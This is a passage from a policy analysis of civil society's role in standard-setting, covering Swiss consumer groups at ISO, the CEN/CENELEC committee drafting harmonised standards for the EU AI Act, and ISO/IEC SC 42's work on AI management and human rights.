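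Whether committees accepted those comments depended a good deal on how the group wrote them. Committees rejected general remarks that came without replacement wording, but accepted most of the written proposals on natural protected areas and on managing the risks of nanomaterials. The tourism committee added a section on handling complaints, and the nanotechnology committee changed a table of the thresholds above which a material needs a safety data sheet. Somebody also had to attend the meetings to learn the committees' reasons, because the minutes often recorded only whether a comment was accepted, noted or refused.

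The failures were on points that ISO or industry had already settled. Consumer groups objected to defining a manufactured nanomaterial by the producer's intention, since what matters to a buyer is whether the product contains the particles. The committee kept the definition because all its earlier documents used it. The groups also wanted to merge three standards on adventure tourism, covering safety management, guides' competence and information for customers. ISO's technical management board refused because the mandate was for three standards. Opposition from the hotel industry also reduced planned environmental requirements for accommodation to guidelines.

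Low attendance by others sometimes gave INTERNORM more power than it had expected. In one ballot it alone determined the Swiss vote. Graz and Hauert report that it was the only member of the Swiss mirror committee to vote, whereas ETUI (2015), a policy brief by the same research team for the unions' research centre, describes it as the only member to reject the draft. The Swiss standards body also asked INTERNORM to lead the mirror committee on tourism, which the hotel industry had deliberately left idle. The associations refused because they feared that others would exploit their participation.

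That fear came up throughout the project, and it seems to have been reasonable, since ISO's later brochure for ISO 45001 listed critics as contributors. ETUI adds that an association that gets its position adopted can't easily take credit, because the final text is the whole committee's work. The association then has trouble explaining to its members why it spent their money on a voluntary document that certification firms will profit from.

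The researchers were evaluating their own project, and by 2015 Hauert was an adviser to ETUC. But they report the failures in detail, call the results mixed, and concede that luck and personal contacts helped. Seven associations in one country, working on two subjects, can't show how often civil society would succeed elsewhere. Some associations stayed away even when others offered to provide money and expertise, so a shortage of these is only part of the problem.

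### Whom do NGOs represent?

Defenders of standards bodies can answer complaints about representation by asking who elected the NGOs. Several of the Colombians Wood interviewed made this point harshly, calling many consumer groups and NGOs unrepresentative, corrupt or ignorant, and describing unions as extortionists. Most of these interviewees were satisfied with the committees, so the accusation suited them, but the question of whom NGOs represent is fair. The public does not elect an NGO's leaders, and while some NGOs have many thousands of paying members, others have a small staff and a grant. Hauert and colleagues note that some research on private rule-making takes the legitimacy of civil society for granted.

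INTERNORM is an example of the representation problem. Its rules excluded commercial interests but didn't require associations to have a minimum number of members or to consult their members about standards. When the group determined the Swiss vote, a few associations and a team of academics spoke for the whole country, a role people would object to giving a few hotel companies.

How much it matters whether NGOs represent the people affected by a standard depends on the reason for including them. Hauert and colleagues set out three arguments that scholars use for participation: it makes decisions easier to accept, affected people have a right to a say, and outsiders know things that experts miss. If NGOs don't represent the people affected, that hardly weakens the argument from knowledge. A section on complaints in a tourism standard can help or harm travellers whoever proposed it, and other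 members can judge the proposal on its merits. It weakens the argument from rights much more, because an environmental group can explain what a hotel will do to a wetland but can't consent on behalf of the people who live beside it.

NGOs can fairly point out that nobody elected the companies and consultants either. But a company's engineer openly speaks for the company, whereas an NGO often claims to speak for other people. Unions can justify that claim better than most NGOs, since their members usually choose their leaders. A union of permanent employees may still know little about informal workers, of whom Colombia has many.

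The more power a group has, the more it should have to show. An NGO that comments without a vote mainly needs to know its subject and be open about its members and funding. If it can cast a deciding vote, it also needs some evidence that the people it speaks for agree with it. This is a reason to let each group choose its own representatives, as the ILO demanded in 2020, rather than let a national body pick a convenient expert and claim that person represents consumers.

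### Whose doubts count

These studies are consistent with the idea of a legitimacy gap, but the gap has to be measured separately for each audience. *Whose legitimacy beliefs count?*, a study of global governance institutions, argues that these institutions choose which groups to seek acceptance from, and that people inside one institution may court different groups with conflicting aims. The 2020 dispute over AFNOR's proposal fits this argument, since ISO's members voted for the proposal but ISO's board held back.

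In Colombia the widest gap was with the Indigenous organisation, whose refusal did not hurt ISO because the organisation neither bought standards nor influenced the companies and ministries that used them. The organisations ISO depended on were mostly satisfied with its reputation. This also explains why the triadic strategy worked for unions, which needed only the ILO to doubt ISO.

The Swiss associations feared that their presence would lend legitimacy to ISO. If most users never ask who took part, the associations' decision to join or stay away has little effect on that legitimacy. A small association with no powerful ally then probably does better to join and get a section on complaints into the text. A boycott makes more sense for an organisation like the ILO, whose withdrawal people would notice, or for a group that can persuade such an organisation to join the boycott.

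Timing also matters. The Colombians who doubted the process relied instead on ISO's familiarity and wide use, and a standard gains both as it spreads. The definition of nanomaterials could not be changed because earlier documents had already used it. A similar trend may exist across whole fields. Dingwerth (2017), in *Field Recognition and the State Prerogative*, found signs that private bodies setting sustainability standards rely less on democratic claims than their predecessors did. Campaigners who want to use doubts about representation therefore have reason to raise them while the subject is still new to the standards body.

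A standard's subject matters mainly where others already have a claim to it. Bjørkholt cites Dingwerth's finding that private standard-setters take more care to look democratic where public regulation already exists. Labour is the clearest case, since parliaments, unions and ILO conventions already deal with it. Bjørkholt also classifies tourism as a societal subject, but no organisation like the ILO protects the interests of hotel guests. The resistance that ISO had to take seriously in tourism came from the hotel industry, which already ran its own labels and classification schemes and did not want a competitor.

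## The European standards for the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets general requirements for makers of high-risk AI systems. The EU has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that spell out what those requirements mean in practice. Unions, consumer groups and environmental NGOs receive public funding to take part, but they cannot vote on the standards.

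### Why the Act leaves the detail to standards

The EU has regulated products in this way since 1985. Legislators agree on "essential requirements", for instance that a toy must not catch fire easily, and the standards bodies write the tests. A harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance only once the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Legislators don't have to argue about test methods, and a committee can update a test without a new law. Natalia Giorgi, who follows AI standards for ETUC, criticises the system but conceded to Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels NGO that monitors corporate lobbying, that a law containing all the technical details would be even more complex (*Bias baked in*, January 2025).

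The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of all AI. These systems include software that sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan. Providers, the companies that make these systems, must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight and make the systems accurate and secure. Most providers are allowed to assess their own systems, so a standard may be the most detailed test anyone applies before a product goes on sale.

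The Act is vague on points that matter greatly to the people AI systems judge. Article 9 requires the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but the Act does not say how much risk that is. While the Act was still a proposal, the consumer organisation ANEC pointed out that it did not define unwanted bias either, and that the standards bodies would have to fill such gaps.

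### What the Commission ordered and what has arrived

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, before the Act passed, the Commission formally asked them to write standards for it, and in 2025 it replaced that request with an amended version. The request covers the duties of providers of high-risk systems, including risk management, data and cybersecurity, as well as quality management and the procedure for assessing a system. The Commission left out ETSI, the third recognised European standards body, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

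The European Commission wanted the standards in 2025, but the committee fell behind. That February, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the officials had found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC set a new target of the last quarter of 2026.

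The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering website Ingenieros.es. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who apply the standard are presumed to comply with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The standards on other subjects will not create such a presumption until the Commission has reviewed and cited them too. A companion report on how the standards fit together, described in StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, will not create a presumption either.

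EN 18286, the first standard to arrive, was one of the furthest removed from the dispute over fundamental rights. A company that sells software for sorting job applications can use it to show that it has proper procedures for designing and monitoring its product, but not that the software treats women fairly, which falls under the Act's rules on risk and data.

### Seats without votes

Regulation 1025/2012 gives ETUC, ANEC, ECOS and Small Business Standards their places in European standards work. Officials call them Annex III organisations, after the part of the Regulation that sets the criteria they must meet. The Commission pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 towards their running costs. Small Business Standards gets €1.65 million for specific activities. These grants cover all subjects, so the organisations must divide the money between AI and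 their other work.

The four have used their places in JTC 21 very differently. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. This gives it considerable influence, because the leader of a working group decides when the group has reached consensus. ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance. ETUC has chaired a task group on inclusiveness since January 2023, and ANEC recently joined as co-chair. The task group publishes a newsletter, surveys the experts and proposes ways to widen participation.

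Other civil society groups take part without Annex III status, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights and the NGO Algorithm Audit. ANEC and BEUC, the European consumer federation, used money from the Mercator Foundation to recruit more. It can take newcomers a long time to start contributing. A non-profit expert told the Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the committee's documents.

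As at ISO, a well-prepared expert can change a sentence in a working group without a vote, but only national standards bodies vote on drafts and on the committee's strategy. To influence those votes, civil society groups have to join the mirror committees country by country, and few have done so. The Observatory found that civil society made up about 4 per cent of the French committee on AI and held two of the 89 places on the British one. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry, and more branches of Philips took part than civil society organisations.

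A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position agreed at home, but can influence that position and choose how firmly to defend it. Microsoft also hosted one of JTC 21's plenary meetings at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November.

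### How many of the experts work for companies

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes should not reveal who said it or who that person works for. The Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people others had described as members, and checked sources such as conference speaker profiles. It found 143 people.

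| Whom they represented | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others, without a breakdown | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies made up 55 per cent of the list. Most company representatives came from European firms, which usually had only one each, and nearly a quarter came from American corporations. Microsoft, IBM and China's Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

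The count is the best public evidence on the committee, but it is incomplete. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the sample covers at most about 70 per cent of them. The Observatory could not confirm every membership, although several insiders thought the list looked accurate. The method may also overstate the share of consultancies, although the Observatory saw no reason to expect that some kinds of expert would advertise their membership more than others. A consultant who mentions JTC 21 on LinkedIn may attract clients, whereas a civil servant has little to gain from doing so.

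The task group on inclusiveness ran its own survey in March 2025, with an apparently opposite result. According to the European Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not say how many people had answered. Two months earlier, it had told the Observatory that industry still made up the majority.

The committee can look dominated by industry or fairly balanced, depending on how consultants are classified. If all 24 consultants in the Observatory's sample had declared themselves independent, 89 of its 143 people, or 62 per cent, would have counted as coming from outside companies. Consultants do not have to reveal their clients publicly, so neither count can establish whether industry dominates the committee.

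Headcounts also don't show how much each person does. An officer on one national AI committee said that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. An anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries, all with the same line manager, raising their hands to make similar points. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for BEUC, described a milder case in which an expert from one country defended a comment from another country's expert, who worked for the same company.

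### Should engineers decide how much discrimination is acceptable?

European standards bodies previously dealt with product safety. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, academics whom the Observatory cites, note that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards as proof of compliance with fundamental rights.

Suppose software for sorting job applications selects 30 of every 100 men for interview and 24 of every 100 equally qualified women. An engineer can measure the gap and a statistician can say how likely it is to be due to chance, but neither can tell from the data whether it is tolerable. Legislators usually decide such questions, and judges do so when somebody sues. Giorgi argues that private organisations should not make decisions about fundamental rights when their members have a financial interest in the answer.

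There is a good case for involving engineers. A right to equal treatment protects nobody if a provider can choose its own test, or test only the cases in which its system performs well. Somebody has to specify which groups to compare and how much data the comparison needs, and lawyers alone would do this badly. Courts also usually act after the harm, whereas a standard can require a provider to look for the problem before it sells the system. The Commission adds that standards need technical expertise, and that the companies that will use them should help write them. It also points out that it reviews the texts before citing them, so standards bodies don't have the final say.

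Under the checklist that the Commission plans to use for that review, a harmonised standard should avoid interpreting the law and be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard for toy flammability can probably meet both conditions. But a standard that sets a maximum gap between men and women interprets the Act, and one that sets no maximum leaves the choice to the provider.

A sensible division would let engineers decide how to measure the gap and legislators or regulators set the limit. Standards could also require providers to document their results. Giorgi lists questions that standards might usefully answer, such as who gets the data and who reads the report. But if no public authority sets a limit, a company can follow every step and still sell a discriminatory system. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work,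 made the same objection. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, also acknowledged that standards tend to focus on process, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

### What civil society changed in the drafts

Atler could trace changes in ISO 26000 because ISO had put the drafts online. CEN and CENELEC restrict working documents to participating bodies, so outsiders cannot follow a clause from one draft to the next or see who proposed a change. Civil society experts told the Observatory that they were improving the protection of rights. Dornier was more cautious, saying that the effect of greater participation would become clear only after the voting.

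The best-documented change concerned the quality management standard. Large American companies wanted to use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI, to meet the Act's quality management requirement. That standard deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products. Unlike the Act, it also uses "risk" to mean risk to the organisation. An expert who sat on both the European and international committees said this would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit.

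JTC 21 eventually agreed to review the international text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The dispute delayed the start of work on the standard by more than a year. Rights groups had good reason to prefer the resulting European text, EN 18286, to a copy of ISO/IEC 42001.

Civil society experts were only partly responsible for this outcome. The Commission also judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, and Hallensleben thought it did not fit the Act well. The expert who had sat on both committees said that nobody had challenged the definition of risk at the international level until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. The Act therefore helped civil society as ILO conventions had helped unions in the ISO 26000 negotiations, by giving experts with few seats a text that the committee could not easily contradict.

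### The faster procedure of October 2025

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure for the AI standards. They asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each text for information and final comments before the public enquiry, when anyone can comment through their national body.

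The boards also shortened the last stage, in which the national bodies normally hold a formal vote after the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC (2025) explained that if the enquiry was positive and they skipped this vote, the committee would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard. They called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the Annex III organisations.

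There was consultation, but the law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that the change could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

The new procedure weakens civil society in the working groups, where it had been strongest. Experts there can argue over each sentence during drafting, but a consumer expert outside the drafting group now sees a nearly finished text. If she points out during the enquiry that the test for hiring software ignores older women, the national bodies can approve the draft anyway and leave her comment for the next edition. Meanwhile, providers can design their products around the first edition and, if the Commission cites it, benefit from the presumption of conformity. Swiss consumer groups had faced the same obstacle with ISO's definition of nanomaterials.

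CEN and CENELEC also had a strong reason to hurry. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, and if the standards were not ready, companies would have had to comply without knowing how regulators would interpret words like "acceptable". Large companies can more easily afford lawyers to work this out than small companies can. Further delay would also have left the people the Act protects without a clear test for providers to meet.

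### The postponement

On 7 May 2026, the European Parliament and member state governments agreed to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July.

AI systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, credit and education must comply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, the date moved by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to the regulation, the dates changed because the standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities. But as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, the rules will apply on the new dates whether or not the standards are ready.

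The delay has a lasting benefit for companies. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply generally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. A recruitment system launched in 2027 might therefore escape requirements it would have had to meet under the original timetable.

Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies had deliberately slowed JTC 21 down because they preferred to keep the work at the international level. The fight over ISO/IEC 42001 fits that suspicion, but it may have been a sincere disagreement about whether the text was good enough. Civil society could also cause delay by insisting on better wording. This might improve a standard, but the delay also strengthened the case for postponing the rules the standard was meant to support.

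The postponement also weakened the argument for the faster procedure. CEN and CENELEC adopted that procedure when the first deadline was ten months away. After the postponement, they could in principle have given the committee time to deal with comments before publication and still left companies some time to prepare.

### Free access to finished standards, but not to the drafting

The most important gain in transparency came from a lawsuit. Standards bodies earn money by selling their texts, and the Commission had refused to give two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, copies of some harmonised standards. The EU's Court of Justice had held in 2016, in *James Elliott Construction*, that harmonised standards are part of EU law. On 5 March 2024, it ruled for the two groups, finding an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards they had requested.

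The European Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law, but holds that a standard becomes part of the law only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. On this reading, people have a right to see EN 18286 but not the unfinished drafts, meeting minutes or experts' contributions. The Commission also argues that it must refuse access to these papers because releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

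In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, demanding among other things that the Commission publish the employers of the experts on JTC 21. The Commission replied that it did not have this information, since the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. But its standardisation request requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have ensured appropriate representation. It is hard to see how the Commission can check those reports without knowing who employs the experts.

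In an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extended to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. That November she asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her findings are not binding, so the Commission can still refuse.

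### Proposals to change the rules

The Observatory wants standards committees to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups. Consultants would have to name their clients, committees would publish minutes and working documents, and the Commission would ensure a better balance of interests.

The Commission rejected this in February 2026. Members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to the committee would exclude any company that makes AI systems and deprive the committee of technical knowledge. Publishing drafts might also hurt the business of CEN and CENELEC, and the Commission regards their internal rules as a matter for them to decide.

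The first objection has some merit, but it does not apply to the Observatory's mildest demand, because a committee can disclose that an expert works for Microsoft without excluding her. Parliaments similarly publish their members' outside interests. The business objection is more serious for publishing drafts, because few people would buy a standard if a nearly identical text were free, but it hardly applies to publishing a list of names and employers.

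Reform of Regulation 1025/2012 has so far reached only the evaluation stage. The Commission's evaluation, published in June 2025, found that the four Annex III organisations had become more active and that EU money covered most of their costs. They still struggled with the length of the process, the way the standards bodies are governed and a shortage of people with the right skills. More money might help with the skills shortage, but it would not give these organisations a vote.

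### Booster or customer in a hurry?

In Wood's terms, the Commission could act as a booster for CEN and CENELEC. It has more power over them than the ILO ever had over ISO, because it can refuse to give their AI standards legal effect. It also helps civil society by part-funding the consumer, environmental and union organisations, asking for reports on participation and sending officials to meetings to explain the law. Its judgement on ISO/IEC 42001 supported the experts who thought the standard gave too little protection.

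But the ILO could have managed well without ISO 26000, whereas the Commission had a law that companies would struggle to apply without standards. The Commission says it urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delays. At JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025, it stressed how urgent the standards were, according to CEN and CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. Because the Commission needed the standards and they were already late, it would find it hard to reject them. Article 41 of the Act lets it write "common specifications" itself if the standards are inadequate, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

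The Commission's interests sometimes align with those of civil society and sometimes with those of the standards bodies, depending on what civil society wants. If an expert from ETUC or ANEC can show that a draft contradicts the Act, the Commission has a reason to support the change, because a court might otherwise find fault with the standard. On requests for more time or published minutes, its interests are closer to those of CEN and CENELEC. Unions also have no votes in the Commission, unlike workers' delegates in the ILO.

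Civil society groups might also find support in the European Parliament or a national government, either of which can formally object to a harmonised standard on the grounds that it does not fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. EN 18286 is the first AI Act standard that could face such an objection after being cited.

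## The ISO/IEC committee on artificial intelligence

When JTC 21 wrote its quality management standard for the AI Act, it had to decide how much to borrow from ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI. A joint committee of ISO and IEC, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, produced that standard. Companies can start using SC 42's texts without approval from any body comparable to the European Commission. ETUC joined the committee in 2020 and wrote parts of one document. Since then, UN agencies and the standards bodies have promised to give human rights more weight in this kind of work.

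### Who takes part in SC 42

ISO and IEC created SC 42 in 2017, and the committee first met in Beijing in April 2018. The American standards body, ANSI, runs the secretariat, and Wael William Diab, also from the United States, has chaired the committee from the start. At its first meeting, SC 42 responded to comments from ISO's technical management board by adding societal concerns to its programme, and the board approved. In 2004 the same board had told the future drafters of ISO 26000 to avoid issues that only political processes can resolve.

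The committee has grown quickly. In December 2020 it had 31 participating members, 16 observers and six published standards, according to ISO. By September 2025 it had 49 participating members, 26 observers, 40 published documents and another 61 in progress, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). The plan also reports that the committee has more than 800 experts and that over a third of its national bodies are from developing countries. It doesn't include the experts' employers, so it doesn't show how many come from companies. The workload alone favours organisations with large staffs over, for example, a union that can follow only a few of the 61 projects.

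In June 2026, ISO listed 26 outside organisations with category A liaison status on SC 42. They include the European Commission, the OECD, the World Economic Forum and industry associations for cloud security and medical technology. ETUC and Consumers International are the only clear civil society organisations among them. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, an NGO, has the more limited category C status, as does the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification firms. About 70 other ISO and IEC committees can also read SC 42's documents, including TC 260, the human resources committee whose plans unions and employers opposed in 2021.

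### A certificate for managing AI

According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 set up a group in October 2019 to consider a management system standard, approved a study justifying one in April 2020 and approved the project that October. ISO and IEC published the standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It requires an organisation that develops or uses AI to adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, and audit itself.

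ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) says that SC 42 aligned the standard with ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, and reports "widespread attention from industry and governments worldwide". The alignment helps certification firms, because a company that already pays for an information security audit can add AI to it.

Some large AI companies obtained certificates early. Amazon's cloud business announced one for several of its AI services in November 2024, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its own in January 2025. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the firms that audit and certify AI management systems, came out later in 2025. Company announcements are a poor guide to how widely organisations have adopted the standard, because companies without a certificate have no reason to say so.

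The organisation also decides which of its activities the management system covers. A bank could have its customer chatbot certified and leave out the software that monitors its call centre staff. The certificate would be genuine, but the staff could learn nothing from it about the system that affects them most.

### What the unions wrote

In April 2020 ETUC joined a European group planning standards on AI. ETUC expected AI to affect recruitment, performance management, health and safety, and dismissals. Much of the drafting was happening at ISO and IEC, so ETUC applied to SC 42 for category A status and received it in September 2020.

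By then SC 42 had approved the study that justified ISO/IEC 42001, and it approved the project a month later. ETUC had therefore missed most of the period when it could most easily have objected to the subject. It concentrated on the working group on trustworthiness, which was preparing a technical report, *Overview of ethical and societal concerns* (TR 24368).

At a meeting on 17 May 2021, ETUC, which had no vote on the committee, took the lead in providing content for the passages on labour practices and a sustainable environment. Members voted on the draft until 14 September and approved it by the end of the year, within sixteen months of ETUC joining the committee. ISO and IEC published it in 2022.

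ETUC says the committee took its contributions substantially into account. This is plausible, because the working group had let ETUC lead on those passages. However, the drafts are not public, so outsiders can't compare ETUC's wording with the final text. In April 2022, SC 42 classed the report as "horizontal", meaning that other committees should be able to draw on it.

A technical report has little force, however. It is informational, and ISO and IEC rules do not allow it to contain requirements. A simple majority of the participating members voting can approve one, whereas a standard needs two-thirds. Suppose a delivery company uses software that sets drivers' routes and pace, and a technical report warns that such software can make work more exhausting. A union representative can quote the warning to the company, but an auditor checking the company against ISO/IEC 42001 can't refuse it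 a certificate for ignoring the warning. By contrast, an auditor can refuse an ISO 45001 certificate to an employer that doesn't consult its workers.

The committee was probably more willing to let a union federation lead the drafting because the paragraph would not be binding, which gave company experts little reason to contest it.

ETUC's passages could matter more if SC 42 used them in a text with greater authority. In April 2023 the committee agreed to ballot its members on a project for guidance on addressing societal concerns and ethical considerations. The guidance was not among the 20 documents that SC 42 published in the two years to September 2025. SC 42 has produced a separate report on the environmental sustainability of AI systems, but neither of its last two plans lists a project on working conditions. Among the new areas in those plans, the closest to labour is how people and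 machines work together in teams.

### The UN human rights office and the engineers

In 2021 the UN Human Rights Council asked the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) to study technical standards for digital technology more broadly, and OHCHR held a consultation in Geneva in February 2023. OHCHR's *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023) argues that engineers make decisions about rights whether or not they mean to. The original protocol for loading web pages, for example, had no built-in encryption, which helped governments carry out mass surveillance. Engineers later added an error code that a website can display when it has blocked a page for legal reasons, so that readers can tell censorship from a technical fault.

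CADE's *Relationship between human rights and technical standards explored in report* summarises OHCHR's recommendations to standards bodies and companies. OHCHR recommends that standards bodies consult the people their standards may affect and publish data on who takes part. It recommends that companies carry out human rights due diligence on their own work in standards committees, which extends Ruggie's idea of due diligence from a company's operations to what its engineers argue for in a working group.

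OHCHR's *Making technical standards work for humanity* (2025) suggests that committees flag projects that could affect rights, review them, and label the finished standards, as ISO already does for the UN Sustainable Development Goals. Such labels can mean little, as SC 42's use of them shows. The committee credits ISO/IEC 42001 with supporting seven of the goals, including the one on life below water, but its plan doesn't explain how a standard on managing AI would support that goal.

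Some lawyers doubt that international standards can protect rights well. Maria Grazia Porcedda, in a chapter on EU law in *Human Rights and ICT Standardisation* (Bedoya, Garnham and colleagues), points out that courts interpret rights differently across jurisdictions and change their interpretations over time. She argues that countries could agree only on a diluted version of these rights, and that such a minimal standard might not be worth the effort.

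ISO 26000 is a partial counterexample to this objection, since the minimum working age it borrows from the ILO is useful even though many countries set a higher one. Porcedda's argument is stronger where there is no treaty to borrow from. For example, no treaty specifies how closely software may track an employee's movements, so a committee that wrote a limit would be inventing it.

ITU's *Comparative study* (2025) reports that experts at ISO often see discussion of human rights as "too political", and that civil society's participation through liaisons "remains limited in practice". The researchers mostly spoke to the standards bodies' own staff and technical representatives, who had little reason to exaggerate these problems.

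### What ISO, IEC and ITU promised in Seoul

ANSI's *Advancing AI Standards Collaboration* (2024) reported that in October 2024 ISO, IEC and ITU announced a joint summit on AI standards. The summit took place in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025, and the three organisations issued their Seoul Statement on the first morning. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) is timed at nine o'clock, so the roughly 270 participants can hardly have negotiated the text there.

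The statement contains four commitments, which ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reproduces in full. ISO, IEC and ITU will:

- incorporate "socio-technical dimensions" in standards, meaning how AI affects people and society in the settings where they use it;
- deepen the understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other;
- strengthen an inclusive community of people who develop and apply the standards;
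- improve cooperation between the public and private sectors on training and other help for countries that need it.

The second commitment mentions human rights, but the promise is only to understand them better. An explanatory sentence adds that standards "should be developed considering human rights throughout the AI lifecycle". The statement sets no deadline and names no treaty that anyone could check a draft against. In the third commitment, ISO, IEC and ITU describe their processes as already inclusive, although ITU's own study had said a month earlier that many such processes were in effect "pay-to-play".

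ISO's president, Sung Hwan Cho, promised more than the statement did, saying that ISO must "systematically include social and human rights considerations" in its work (ITPro, *Technical standards bodies hope to deliver AI success with ethical development practices*, 2025). The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, NGOs, academics and investors, took part in the summit and welcomed the statement as a first step.

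Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) also objects that many current texts replace rights with words such as "ethics" or "trust", and that some AI standards refer only to "applicable legal requirements". In a country with no privacy law, a company that uses cameras to judge the emotions of its call centre staff might satisfy such a clause without changing anything.

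### What has changed in the procedure

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has gone further than ISO or IEC. In late 2025 it was considering a proposal for human rights checks at three points: when members approve a project, when the draft is mature and before publication. At each point, participants would ask whether the work is likely to affect human rights and, if so, get advice before continuing. The weakness is that the engineers would answer the question themselves, including those who think human rights are too political to discuss.

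ITU is drafting similar guidelines for its own committees, and OHCHR is asking outsiders for comments. The guidelines contain 15 screening questions for use before work starts, once there is a draft, and before adoption. OHCHR's *Technical Standards and Human Rights* (2026), a presentation to internet engineers in July, described the guidelines as still under discussion. It listed as good practice ETSI's checks and an Australian project in which the human rights commissioner works with the national standards body on AI. The presentation came seven months after the Seoul Statement and gave no example from ISO or IEC.

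The European Commission, OHCHR and ITU held a seminar on human rights and ICT standardisation in April 2026, and about 100 people took part live, according to IEEE's *Seminar on Human Rights and ICT Standardisation* (2026). Seminars may change engineers' attitudes over time, but they don't give people outside a committee the right to see drafts or object to them.

UN agencies have some access to SC 42. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, became a liaison in 2022, and ITU and the UN's industrial development agency also have category A status. OHCHR is not a liaison. The table compares the liaisons' rights with what the ILO obtained from ISO in 2005.

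| | ILO memorandum, 2005 | Category A liaison with SC 42 | Seoul Statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the text | Full consistency with ILO standards | None | "Considering human rights" |
| Outside review | The ILO, before each main draft went out | Comments during drafting | None |
| If the reviewer objects | ISO had to send the objection to all members before they voted | The committee must respond to the comment | Not covered |

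Liaison status therefore does not give any UN agency the formal review that the ILO had. UNESCO could tell SC 42 that a draft on hiring software conflicted with its AI principles, but the ordinary rules would not require ISO and IEC to send that objection to every national body before the vote.

ISO also has less reason to grant such a right than it had in 2005, when it was unsure of its authority on social questions. SC 42 has had societal concerns in its programme since 2018, its membership is growing, and companies already pay for certificates. The OECD, UNESCO and ITU lend it some standing and have not asked for a veto or a guaranteed hearing. ITU also publishes technical standards and signed the Seoul Statement as a partner, so it is badly placed to act as an outside check.

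The ILO is not among SC 42's liaisons, and the public record does not show whether it has asked to review AI drafts. In such a review it could defend its Convention 111 on discrimination in employment, which applies to a company that uses software to choose whom to hire. In 2024 ETUC asked for a new agreement between the ILO and ISO, which could cover such questions if both organisations agreed. Software that predicts crime or allocates housing would remain outside the ILO's field, so NGOs would need OHCHR to obtain a right of review for those uses. NGOs have no votes in OHCHR, just as they had none over Ruggie's framework.

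## Whether these strategies work for advanced AI

SC 42 writes standards for any organisation that uses AI, from banks to hospitals. The most detailed rules for advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them) mostly come from elsewhere, and some of the groups that write them have no committee that a union or NGO could join. The earlier strategies depended on a standards body's need for acceptance, so whether they work for advanced AI depends on who writes the rules and whose approval those writers need.

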